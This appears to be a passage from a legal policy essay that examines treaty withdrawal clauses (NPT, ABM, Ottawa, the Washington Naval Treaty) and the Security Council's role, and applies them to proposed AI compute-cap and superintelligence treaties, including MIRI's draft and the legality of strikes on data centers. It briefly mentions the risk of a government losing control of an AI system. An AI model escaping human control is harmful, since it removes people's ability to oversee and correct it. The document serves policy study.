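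Joyner cites as precedent the American withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union whose withdrawal clause was nearly the same as the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President George W. Bush cited a changed world and the danger from terrorists and rogue states, not any particular extraordinary event. No state, Russia included, disputed the legal right to leave. Bunn and Timerbaev answer that the ABM Treaty had only two parties and did not mention the Security Council. That difference affects who must receive notice, but it has little effect on who decides whether withdrawal is justified, because the two clauses use the same words on that point.

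A committee of New York lawyers reached a similar view in NYCLA (2007), noting that the NPT has no procedure for testing a departing state's good faith and that its parties have never amended Article X to create one. The treaty's text supports Joyner's view, as does the history of the 1963 draft, whose drafters considered a collective review but dropped it.

None of this limits the Security Council's separate powers under Chapter VII. If the drafters of an AI treaty want someone other than the departing state to judge its reasons for leaving, they would have to name that judge in the text. Some governments would then probably decline to sign.

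### How often states leave

States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21. Of 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost at least one member. Some of these exits were routine updates, as when a state left an old labor convention on ratifying its replacement. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counts only cases where one state leaves while the others remain, and finds 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or about one for every 130.

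Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, drew a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two states. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, reports that 60 percent had an exit clause. The usual notice period was twelve or six months. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had no exit clause. Governments therefore sometimes accept security commitments without a written right to leave, though large arms control treaties nearly always include one.

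None of these figures shows that exit clauses bring in members, which would require comparing similar treaties with and without a clause. A low exit rate is also ambiguous, since states may stay because a treaty suits them or because it requires nothing of them. Wide agreement doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last, either. A law review article, *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties made by overwhelming consensus have often been fragile, and that sturdy ones have often come out of hard disagreement.

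Schmidt offers some evidence on what keeps members in. He took the first exit from each of 222 treaties and compared how often members and non-members of the treaty made new agreements with the departing state, before and after it left. In the seven years after the exit, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state, while non-members showed no similar reaction. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Losing this cooperation is a real penalty, but a modest one for a government that believes its survival is at stake.

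Treaty drafters can delay a state's exit without forbidding it. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined 107 days later. The clause did not prevent him from giving notice again in 2025.

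Omitting an exit clause can also keep a state bound, at least formally. In 1997 North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted a long-overdue report to the committee. However, reporting to a committee is a far smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

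The law is also unsettled on whether a state may leave a disarmament treaty that does not mention withdrawal. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft of the Vienna Convention's rules in 1963, wanted to list disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on such lists and settled for the vaguer test in Article 56.

### Five exits from the landmine convention

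The 1997 Ottawa convention bans antipersonnel landmines. More than 160 states joined it, although China, Russia and the United States did not. Its exit clause is stricter than the NPT's. A departing state must give six months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a full explanation of its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

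No state had left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June of that year, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat from Russia as their reason. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

A defender of free consent could point out that the five governments withdrew openly, gave reasons and kept to the notice period, when they could have laid mines in secret. But years of near-universal membership in Europe did not keep them in the convention once they felt threatened by a neighbor that had never joined. A state that stays out of a treaty can therefore lead some members to leave.

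The rule on armed conflict did little more than keep Ukraine formally in the convention. It is meant to keep states in when they are most tempted to use mines, but it applies only to a state that is already fighting when its withdrawal notice expires. A government that expects a war therefore has a reason to leave early. Ukraine was already at war and could not do so, and in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

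### Four months' notice for an AI agreement

The most detailed proposal for an exit clause in an AI treaty also starts from the danger posed by a state outside the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Some states outside the agreement can also develop advanced AI, though on a much smaller scale. The members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they keep to the agreement mainly out of concern for their reputations.

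The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In the meantime a member could leave because of extraordinary events, as under the NPT, on four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on one scenario. An outsider that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center to house them. The members want to be free to move ahead before it finishes. Finke cites construction times from the research group Epoch AI, in which the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four. A member that gave notice on the day work began would be free just as the fastest builder finished.

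Finke also compares the four-month notice period with past practice. It is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analyzed, so it is on the short side but not unusual. The NPT's notice period is three months, though Finke's appendix wrongly gives it as six.

The reasoning holds for that scenario if the members detect the construction at once. But it makes four months the longest wait a member could accept. Finke does not consider how much warning the other members need when one leaves, and that exit is the more dangerous one if the state leaving is the United States or China.

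Such a state would already have the chips, in data centers it had kept using for permitted work, so it could start an oversized training run on the day its notice expired. It could also spend the four months preparing, because a cap on computing power does not restrict work on algorithms or training data.

How useful four months' notice would be depends on whether the other members have comparable data centers. A rival that has them could give its own notice the next day and be free one day after the first state. Neither would gain much of a head start, although the agreement would be over. A member without them would have to build them. If it started on the day it heard of the withdrawal and built as fast as anyone has, it would finish as the notice expired. On the 12-month schedule, it would finish eight months later. That delay would be longer than the current American lead over China,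 which Finke puts at about seven months on average.

Four months' notice might therefore be enough between the United States and China, provided that inspectors kept checking both until the last day, but it would not protect most other members. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, requires twelve months' notice, which would close the eight-month gap. But it would also bring back the problem that Finke set out to solve, since a member facing an outsider that builds in four months would remain bound for another eight months.

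No single notice period suits both a rising outsider and a member that leaves on its own. It would probably be better to respond to the outsider by raising the cap for all members together, and to keep a long notice period for the lone departure. Finke's design already has a cap that rises in steps, but the steps depend on progress on safety.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of battle fleets. But that treaty did allow states to withdraw from the end of 1936, and Japan gave its two years' notice in time to leave on the first possible date. The treaty is therefore a precedent for a fixed period of commitment rather than for a treaty without an exit.

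Finke also suggests that if an outsider caught up, a member of a treaty with no exit clause might still be able to withdraw under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. But the article applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had planned for an outsider catching up could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

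### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has a mechanism for reviewing compliance. It has no inspectors and sets no limit on how powerful an AI system may be.

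The negotiators had to choose between strict rules and wide membership. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) finds that the European Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, valued broad participation over an ambitious text. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also wanted flexibility, above all for private companies. The resulting treaty exempts national security uses and most private sector activity.

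EU members gave up little by agreeing to the convention, because complying with the EU's own AI Act would already satisfy it. This fits poorly with the theory that a right to leave lets negotiators agree on deeper duties. Although a party can leave at any time, without giving reasons, and is free after a little over three months, the negotiators still won wide support by asking for less.

The first signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. But the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It was still not in force in November 2025, fourteen months after it opened for signature.

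China, India and Russia took no part in drafting the treaty. According to Hoxtell, some in the American government saw it as a tool in the contest with China, which is unlikely to have made it more attractive to the Chinese government. States outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the treaty, such as China, can join only once it is in force, and only if all the existing parties agree to the invitation.

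## The case for backing a treaty with Council decisions

Some diplomats and lawyers want to back treaties with Security Council decisions because the Council can bind holdout states, which a treaty alone cannot do. The treaty would supply the detailed rules and the inspectors, since the Council seldom writes technical rules and has no permanent inspectors of its own. The Council would extend those rules to holdout states or penalize states that leave the treaty. Most of these proposals concern the NPT and date from after January 2003, when North Korea announced its withdrawal and the Council took no action.

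### Acting on a notice of withdrawal

In *NPT Withdrawal* (2005), Bunn and Rhinelander urged the Council to examine every notice of withdrawal as a possible threat to the peace. The Council would study the state's reasons when the notice arrived, and could use the three months before the exit took effect to find out whether the state had kept its promises. A panel of former ministers and presidents, convened by the UN Secretary-General, had recently recommended an immediate check of this kind, ordered by the Council if necessary. If the Council concluded that the state was leaving to build nuclear weapons and that this threatened the peace, it could delay or forbid the exit, attach conditions to it, or authorize force.

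The departing state's safeguards agreement still applies during the notice period, so inspectors already have a legal right to visit its declared nuclear sites. If the Council acted then, it would only need to back the inspectors and perhaps widen their access. After the exit, the Council could still act, but it would have to order the state to let inspectors back in.

Bunn and Rhinelander also argue that Article X contains consent to Council action, since the parties agreed to send the Council their withdrawal notices and reasons. This infers a lot from a duty to notify. The argument is also unnecessary, because every UN member has already accepted the Council's Chapter VII decisions. A more serious weakness of the proposal is that neither the NPT nor the Charter obliges the Council to respond to a notice. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested an automatic review. But a review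 can lead to a binding order only if the Council votes for one, and China had been unwilling to let it act against North Korea.

### What a departing state would have to give up

Under the NPT, a country can import reactors, learn to enrich uranium and build up stocks of nuclear material, all legally and under inspection. If it then leaves the treaty, it keeps all of this. Several governments have proposed ways to stop such a country from using what it keeps for weapons.

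At a 2004 meeting of NPT parties, France argued that a state should remain responsible after leaving for violations it committed as a member. It added that the Council could bar such a state from using materials, facilities or technology it had acquired from others as a member, and that the state should return them. Germany wanted all equipment, technology and know-how a state had obtained through membership to stay under safeguards forever. It also proposed that a state in breach of the treaty should have no right to withdraw. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes a proposal by Luxembourg that covered all the nuclear materials and facilities a country already had. A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities likewise wanted safeguards to continue on everything a country possessed on the day it left.

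These proposals differ greatly in practice. Bunn and Rhinelander could not say what North Korea would have had to give up under the French proposal. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean scientists and supplied a research reactor, but that help began in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea made its plutonium from fuel burned in a reactor it had copied from a published British design, and the uranium probably came largely from its own mines. A duty to return foreign goods would have covered very little of this program. The proposals from Luxembourg and the Stanford and Princeton group would have covered the copied reactor, because they apply to what a country has, regardless of where it came from.

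An AI regime would face the same problem. Its members could demand the return of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But a government can copy a trained model before returning them, and its engineers will remember what they learned. Keeping inspectors in the country would therefore matter more than getting equipment back.

### A resolution adopted in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left the NPT, proposed in 2020 that the Council settle the consequences of withdrawal before the next case arose. According to Ford, Goldschmidt accepted that nobody can deny a party the right to leave, because Article X grants it. He wanted the Council to adopt a binding resolution that named no country and would apply to any state that met its conditions.

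Under the plan, if the IAEA found a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, its inspectors would gain wider powers there. The resolution would define a state's notice of withdrawal in advance as a threat to the peace under Article 39, so the Council would not have to argue about the finding in the middle of a crisis. After the state withdrew, its most sensitive plants, which can produce bomb material, would stay under "irreversible" safeguards. The state could not make weapons with any material or facility that the IAEA had safeguarded.

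These irreversible safeguards would use the IAEA's older type of agreement, which covers specified items and does not depend on NPT membership. Goldschmidt also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, to require these agreements before any transfer. As an alternative, he suggested treating a withdrawal notice as a threat only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation.

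A standing resolution would partly reverse the effect of the veto. Under Bunn and Rhinelander's procedure, a permanent member can protect an ally by vetoing any action on the ally's notice of withdrawal. Goldschmidt's resolution would require the ally to keep accepting inspectors without a new vote. A permanent member that wanted to release its ally would have to persuade the Council to repeal the resolution, and any other permanent member could veto the repeal. Sanctions on a state that expelled its inspectors would probably still need a vote, which an ally could veto, because in Ford's account the finding of a threat only allows the Council to decide on consequences later.

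### What the Council and the NPT's parties have adopted

The Council took up parts of this program in resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009 at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama. Four of its paragraphs, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), deal with states that leave the NPT or never joined:

- **Paragraph 4** calls upon states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states and to follow its terms until they do.
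- **Paragraph 17** commits the Council to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the reasons given, and affirms that a state remains responsible for earlier violations.
- **Paragraph 18** encourages exporters to reserve a right to demand their nuclear goods back if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement or the IAEA's Board finds it in breach. The right would extend to any bomb-usable material made with those goods.
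- **Paragraph 20** urges exporters to require that safeguards continue on the goods they supplied even if the buyer's general agreement ends.

Ford calls the resolution non-binding because the Council merely "encouraged" and "urged" exporters to act. He is right about those paragraphs. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and nothing in the text orders a departing state to do anything. But the soft wording matters less in some places. Treaty law already held a departing state responsible for its earlier breaches, so no order was needed. An exporter that follows the Council's advice also puts the buyer under a contractual duty that lasts after it leaves the NPT. This works only if the buyer agrees to the terms, and it doesn't cover anything the buyer built for itself.

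The promise in paragraph 17 comes closest to what Bunn and Rhinelander had asked for, but it does not commit any Council member to vote for anything. No state gave notice of withdrawal between 2009 and the NPT's Review Conference in spring 2026, so the Council did not have to keep the promise.

Australia, Austria, Canada and eight other states continued to raise the subject in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper that listed discouraging withdrawal among its topics for the 2026 conference. In *War in the Middle East*, Mukhatzhanova (2026) expected that fears of an Iranian withdrawal might revive the question of how to respond if a state leaves.

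The 2026 NPT review conference adopted nothing on withdrawal. It ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome document, the third review conference in a row to do so, the United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The UN's summary of the final draft lists five themes, and withdrawal is not one of them. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

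In the last round of talks, the conference's president also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear program, apparently because Russia objected. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* notes that the parties do not recognize North Korea's exit as legally valid. Because no other state has claimed to leave, it is hard for them to agree on the consequences of leaving. The Council does not need the parties' permission to act before the next review conference in 2031, but a request from them would have made a standing resolution easier to defend.

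### Syria in 2013

The Council has once made a disarmament treaty's terms binding on a holdout state as that state was joining. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 14 September, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria submitted its accession the same day, but the convention would not formally enter into force for it until 14 October.

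On 27 September the convention's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), set a timetable for destroying the weapons by mid-2014. Hours later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to follow the OPCW's decision and forbade it to keep or acquire chemical weapons. The OPCW set the technical terms and provided the inspectors, while the resolution would bind Syria even if it left the convention. A treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void, which might cast doubt on Syria's accession under threat of air strikes. Syria's duty to obey the Council, however, did not depend on that accession.

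This was possible because Russia, Syria's protector on the Council, had helped to design the plan, and because Syria preferred giving up its declared weapons to being bombed. By the end of June 2014, Syria had shipped out the last of its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. But it had not declared everything, and UN and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in April 2017. Under Resolution 2118, the Council was to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, but doing so required another vote. In February 2017, when other members proposed sanctions over chemical attacks, Russia, which had supported the resolution, vetoed them along with China.

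### Would the permanent members agree in advance?

The main objection to a standing resolution is that the permanent members would have to vote for it before any crisis, and some have reasons not to. Ford, who was a senior American nonproliferation official until January 2021, mostly blames Russia and China. In his view, both tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies, and neither wants to make leaving the NPT too hard for states like Iran. This is a rival's account of their motives, but it fits China's conduct over North Korea.

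Ford also describes resistance from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Many of its members consider the NPT unfair, because five states may keep nuclear weapons and have not disarmed as they promised. They are reluctant to make the treaty harder to leave, even if only for states that have broken it. These governments have no veto, but any seven Council members can stop a resolution by abstaining.

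Supporters can reply that the permanent members may agree on a general withdrawal rule more easily before a particular ally is involved. A government that does not know who will leave next has to consider the rule's effect on its rivals as well as its friends. Ford himself supports this to some extent, because he expects Russia and China to fiercely oppose a nuclear-armed American ally. Prominent South Korean politicians have called for their country to consider building nuclear weapons. A general rule would restrain both South Korea and Iran, so each side would gain something.

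The Council's record only partly supports the reply. The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously, without naming a country, but that resolution dealt mainly with private actors, whom no permanent member wished to protect. In 2009 it agreed unanimously on paragraphs about states that leave the NPT, again without naming one, but the wording was not binding. The permanent members also have a good idea of who might leave, because Iran has repeatedly threatened to. An early vote would probably improve the odds of agreement, but not by much while the states likely to leave are so well known.

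The United States might hesitate too. Ford argues that a country such as Poland or Japan could have a sound reason to leave if American protection collapsed and it faced invasion by a nuclear power. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as permitting even their use when a state's survival is at stake, but the Court said it could not decide whether such use would be lawful. His policy point does not depend on the opinion and makes a rule against every withdrawal harder for Washington to accept.

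Goldschmidt's narrower version, limited to states that the IAEA has found in violation, avoids much of this difficulty. It is easier to justify and more likely to pass. But it would not cover a state that obeyed every rule, built up its permitted facilities and then left. Under an AI regime, such a state might be the most dangerous, because it would already have the data centers for an oversized training run.

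Ford also raises the objection that it seems unfair to change the terms of withdrawal for states that joined the NPT when it plainly allowed them to leave. The founders of an AI treaty could avoid this objection by asking the Council to adopt the resolution when the treaty opened for signature. Every government would then know the consequences of leaving before it joined, though some might decide not to join for that reason. States that stayed out could still complain that they had agreed to none of this, and the legal doubts about general resolutions would support their complaint.

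### Referral and outsiders in AI treaty drafts

Recent AI treaty proposals have made little use of the Security Council. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Some leading models had already passed that level. Article II of the draft requires each party to report to the Council any "individual or group" it suspects of developing highly dangerous AI. This wording fits a company or a terrorist organization better than a government, and no article specifies what should happen after the report.

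The draft's withdrawal clause copies the NPT's language on extraordinary events and supreme interests, but lengthens the notice period to six months and drops the requirement to notify the Security Council. A departing state would send its notice and reasons only to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, who could bring the matter to the Council under Article 99 of the Charter but would not have to. The Council would therefore routinely learn of suspicious laboratories but might not be told that a major AI power was withdrawing.

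The treaty would enter into force once two states had ratified it, so almost every country could still be a non-party. The draft lets non-parties join but has no other rules on how members should treat them. Members would settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A member worried about a non-party's training run would have to rely on the Council's ordinary powers or on its own diplomacy.

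Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold as long as government AI safety institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. To be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China as parties, and member states would have final responsibility for enforcing it. Its listed provisions do not cover withdrawal, states outside the treaty or referral to the Security Council. To attract reluctant states, Scholefield and colleagues rely mainly on trade and on sharing the benefits of AI.

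A Council decision could back either design, as resolution 2118 backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but drafters would have to settle who may change the rules. An international agency would adjust the computing limits under the 2023 draft, and the safety institutes would under the 2025 proposal. If the Council ordered all states to obey the limits as revised, it would give a technical body power over countries that had never joined the treaty. If it fixed the limits in the resolution, they would soon be out of date, and any permanent member could veto an update. The Council avoided this problem in 2013 because it was endorsing a single OPCW decision about one country, with a deadline less than a year away.

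A standing resolution requiring every state that left the treaty to keep accepting inspectors would also bind the United States and China. Either could veto sanctions against itself, but neither could repeal the duty without the other's consent. They might accept this if the resolution lapsed after, for example, five years unless the Council renewed it, although either country could then end the duty by vetoing the renewal.

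Scholefield and colleagues suspect that governments may accept an AI treaty only in reaction to concrete harm. The Council has similarly acted in response to specific events, adopting resolution 1373 after the September 2001 attacks, resolution 1540 after the exposure of the Pakistani smuggling network, and resolution 2118 after the sarin attack near Damascus. Supporters of a standing resolution on AI would therefore benefit from having a text ready before the first serious incident, since the permanent members might not stay willing to vote for it for long afterwards.

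## The case for a coalition that restricts and deters states outside its treaty

A coalition of the states that make AI chips needs only the agreement of its own members, whereas a standing Security Council resolution on AI would need nine votes and no veto. Supporters of a coalition think it does not need to bind outsiders, as long as its members can keep the necessary equipment from them and deter them from building a dangerous system without that equipment.

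*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes this idea in a full draft treaty from the research group MIRI. The draft would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds such a system with present methods, so a single holdout could defeat the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but restrained nobody else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

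Article I of the draft therefore goes further than the NPT. It bars members from developing superintelligence and also requires them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from developing it.

### A council of two

The draft's executive council starts with two members, the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and updates the rules. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the same cap as the 2023 draft treaty. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

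Other members can recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect when the two council members, the United States and China, agree on it. A state that joined would accept in advance whatever those two later decided. UN members make a similar commitment to the Security Council, but that council has 15 members. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council had 15 members, the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones, and decided most questions by majority.

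Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because it can change the rules faster, and they allow it to expand. But a smaller council gives countries such as India less reason to join. It also weakens short-notice inspections, which need the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

### Keeping chips from outsiders

Article VI normally lets members sell AI chips to each other, with the technical body tracking each sale. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, needs the council's consensus, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties face a presumption of denial. Members also need permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, which includes the chips in a great deal of ordinary electronics.

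Restricting outsiders' access to AI chips could work because few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan could not easily sign as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules by declaration, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though the coalition could end that access too.

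A supplier embargo does not need the buyer's consent, and nuclear exporters have run one for decades. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Each member applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licenses. Since 1992 the guidelines have barred most nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, though the group exempted India in 2008. During the Cold War, a Western committee called CoCom also restricted sales of semiconductors and other technology to the Communist bloc.

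Neither embargo fully worked. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company evaded CoCom's controls to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. North Korea got around nuclear suppliers' controls by copying a published reactor design. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that precedents show a measure is feasible but don't show that it will be effective.

The record on AI chips is mixed as well. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet in 2026 Finke put the American lead at only about seven months. The lead might have been shorter without the controls, but they have not kept China away from the frontier. However, China is an unusually hard target because it has its own chip industry. It would also be inside the coalition under the draft. Most other countries would find it much harder to replace chips they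 could no longer buy.

Smuggling is a bigger problem for the coalition because the cap is low. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. A thousand would need about twelve days and would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 such chips but are unsure about those with 1,000. One illegal run of this size would probably do little harm, since they set the cap below the level they consider dangerous with current methods.

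But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft treaty leaves training runs below 10^22 unmonitored. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year, which would shorten the four years to about fourteen months.

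To slow this, the draft bans the relevant research and forbids members and their citizens to fund, teach or publish it anywhere. In a November 2025 post on states outside the agreement, MIRI also worries that a few leading researchers might move to a non-party. It accepts that an outsider's research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks a state with little computing power would need many years. That seems plausible if the coalition's own research really stops. Until it does, outsiders can keep learning from what the coalition's laboratories publish, so the later the coalition forms, the less it can delay them by denying them chips.

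### The price of leaving

Article XV of the draft copies the NPT's withdrawal formula but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help the other states ensure it cannot train dangerous systems afterwards. It must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment into council-approved custody abroad or permanently disable them. This requirement goes beyond France's proposal for the NPT, which would have made a departing state return only what it had acquired from others.

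The duty to hand over chips is legally sound because the state is still a party during the notice period. But a state that leaves to build superintelligence is the least likely to comply. If the state is the United States or China, it can also veto the council's approval of where the chips go, and neither Article III nor Article XV suspends its vote.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and suggest some that do not depend on the departing state's goodwill. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. Members could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them. The first two need secure hardware that does not yet exist, and all three would require a great power to accept that a rival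 could turn off its computers.

After the year is over, the former member can still face what the draft calls protective actions, which range up to military strikes. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent resolution 1718, in which the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The precedent does not fit because the Council's authority over North Korea came from the UN Charter, to which North Korea was still a party. A treaty's members have no such authority over a state outside it, and they cannot give it to themselves.

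The draft supports a better argument against a state that has left. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a departing party "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and the state would have accepted Article XV when it joined. The members could rely on that consent to continue inspections or trade penalties after the exit. The argument would not help them against a state that never joined, and it could not make an otherwise illegal attack lawful.

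### Refusing to sell, breaking a promise and using force

Article XII would let any member act against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members should first try steps such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, members may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers. The law treats these measures very differently.

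Refusing to sell chips to outsiders is the easiest of the coalition's measures to defend. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. A coalition therefore needs no special right to withhold its chips from an outsider. The draft's Article I also declares that only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence. This is unobjectionable as a promise among members about what they will sell, but it cannot make it illegal for an outsider to keep the chips it has or make its own.

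A refusal to trade can still break another agreement. In the same judgment, the Court found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. Many potential holdouts belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally prohibit export bans between members. The rules have a security exception for emergencies in international relations, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review whether an emergency existed.

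The coalition would have a good case for withholding AI chips under that exception. MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services from outsiders would be harder to defend, because one of MIRI's reasons for it is that foreign firms might undercut the coalition's own firms. A Council decision would settle most of these doubts, because WTO rules exempt actions that members take under their UN Charter obligations to keep the peace.

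Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the use of force, and the two accepted exceptions are self-defense and authorization by the Security Council. In *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Koplow (2016) considers whether a disarmament treaty could set up its own body, with no veto, to approve military action. He concludes that the Charter was designed to prevent this, since under Article 103 it overrides any other treaty.

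MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes Article XII as acknowledging states' right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations. The draft "authorizes" these operations, but its parties have no power to authorize them against a non-party. The parties can promise each other not to retaliate for such an operation and not to call it aggression. A non-party has made no such promise, and if the attack is unlawful, it may defend itself and ask its allies for help.

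Appealing to the Security Council could solve this problem, but coalition members do not have to wait for the Council's answer or accept a refusal. The United States and China could veto any resolution condemning them. To pass a resolution authorizing force, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Such a resolution would put them in a strong legal position, because their permission would come from the Council rather than their own treaty.

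### Self-defense against a data center

Without the Council, the coalition has to rely on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". According to Article XII of the draft, the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. If a superintelligence could kill everyone soon after someone built it, a state that waited for the attack would have no chance to respond.

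Many lawyers read Article 51 strictly and reject any use of force before an attack has begun. Others accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defense so immediate that it left no time to deliberate.

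Few accept the use of force against a danger that may develop later. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and said it was defending itself against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

Article XII resembles the Israeli argument more than Webster's. It requires evidence that someone is working on superintelligence or is about to start, not that an attack is near. Article II also presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond the draft's limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover an unauthorized training run slightly above 10^24 operations, although developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models on that scale by mid-2025. There may also be no attacker in the ordinary sense, since the government might want only a profitable product and lose control of it.

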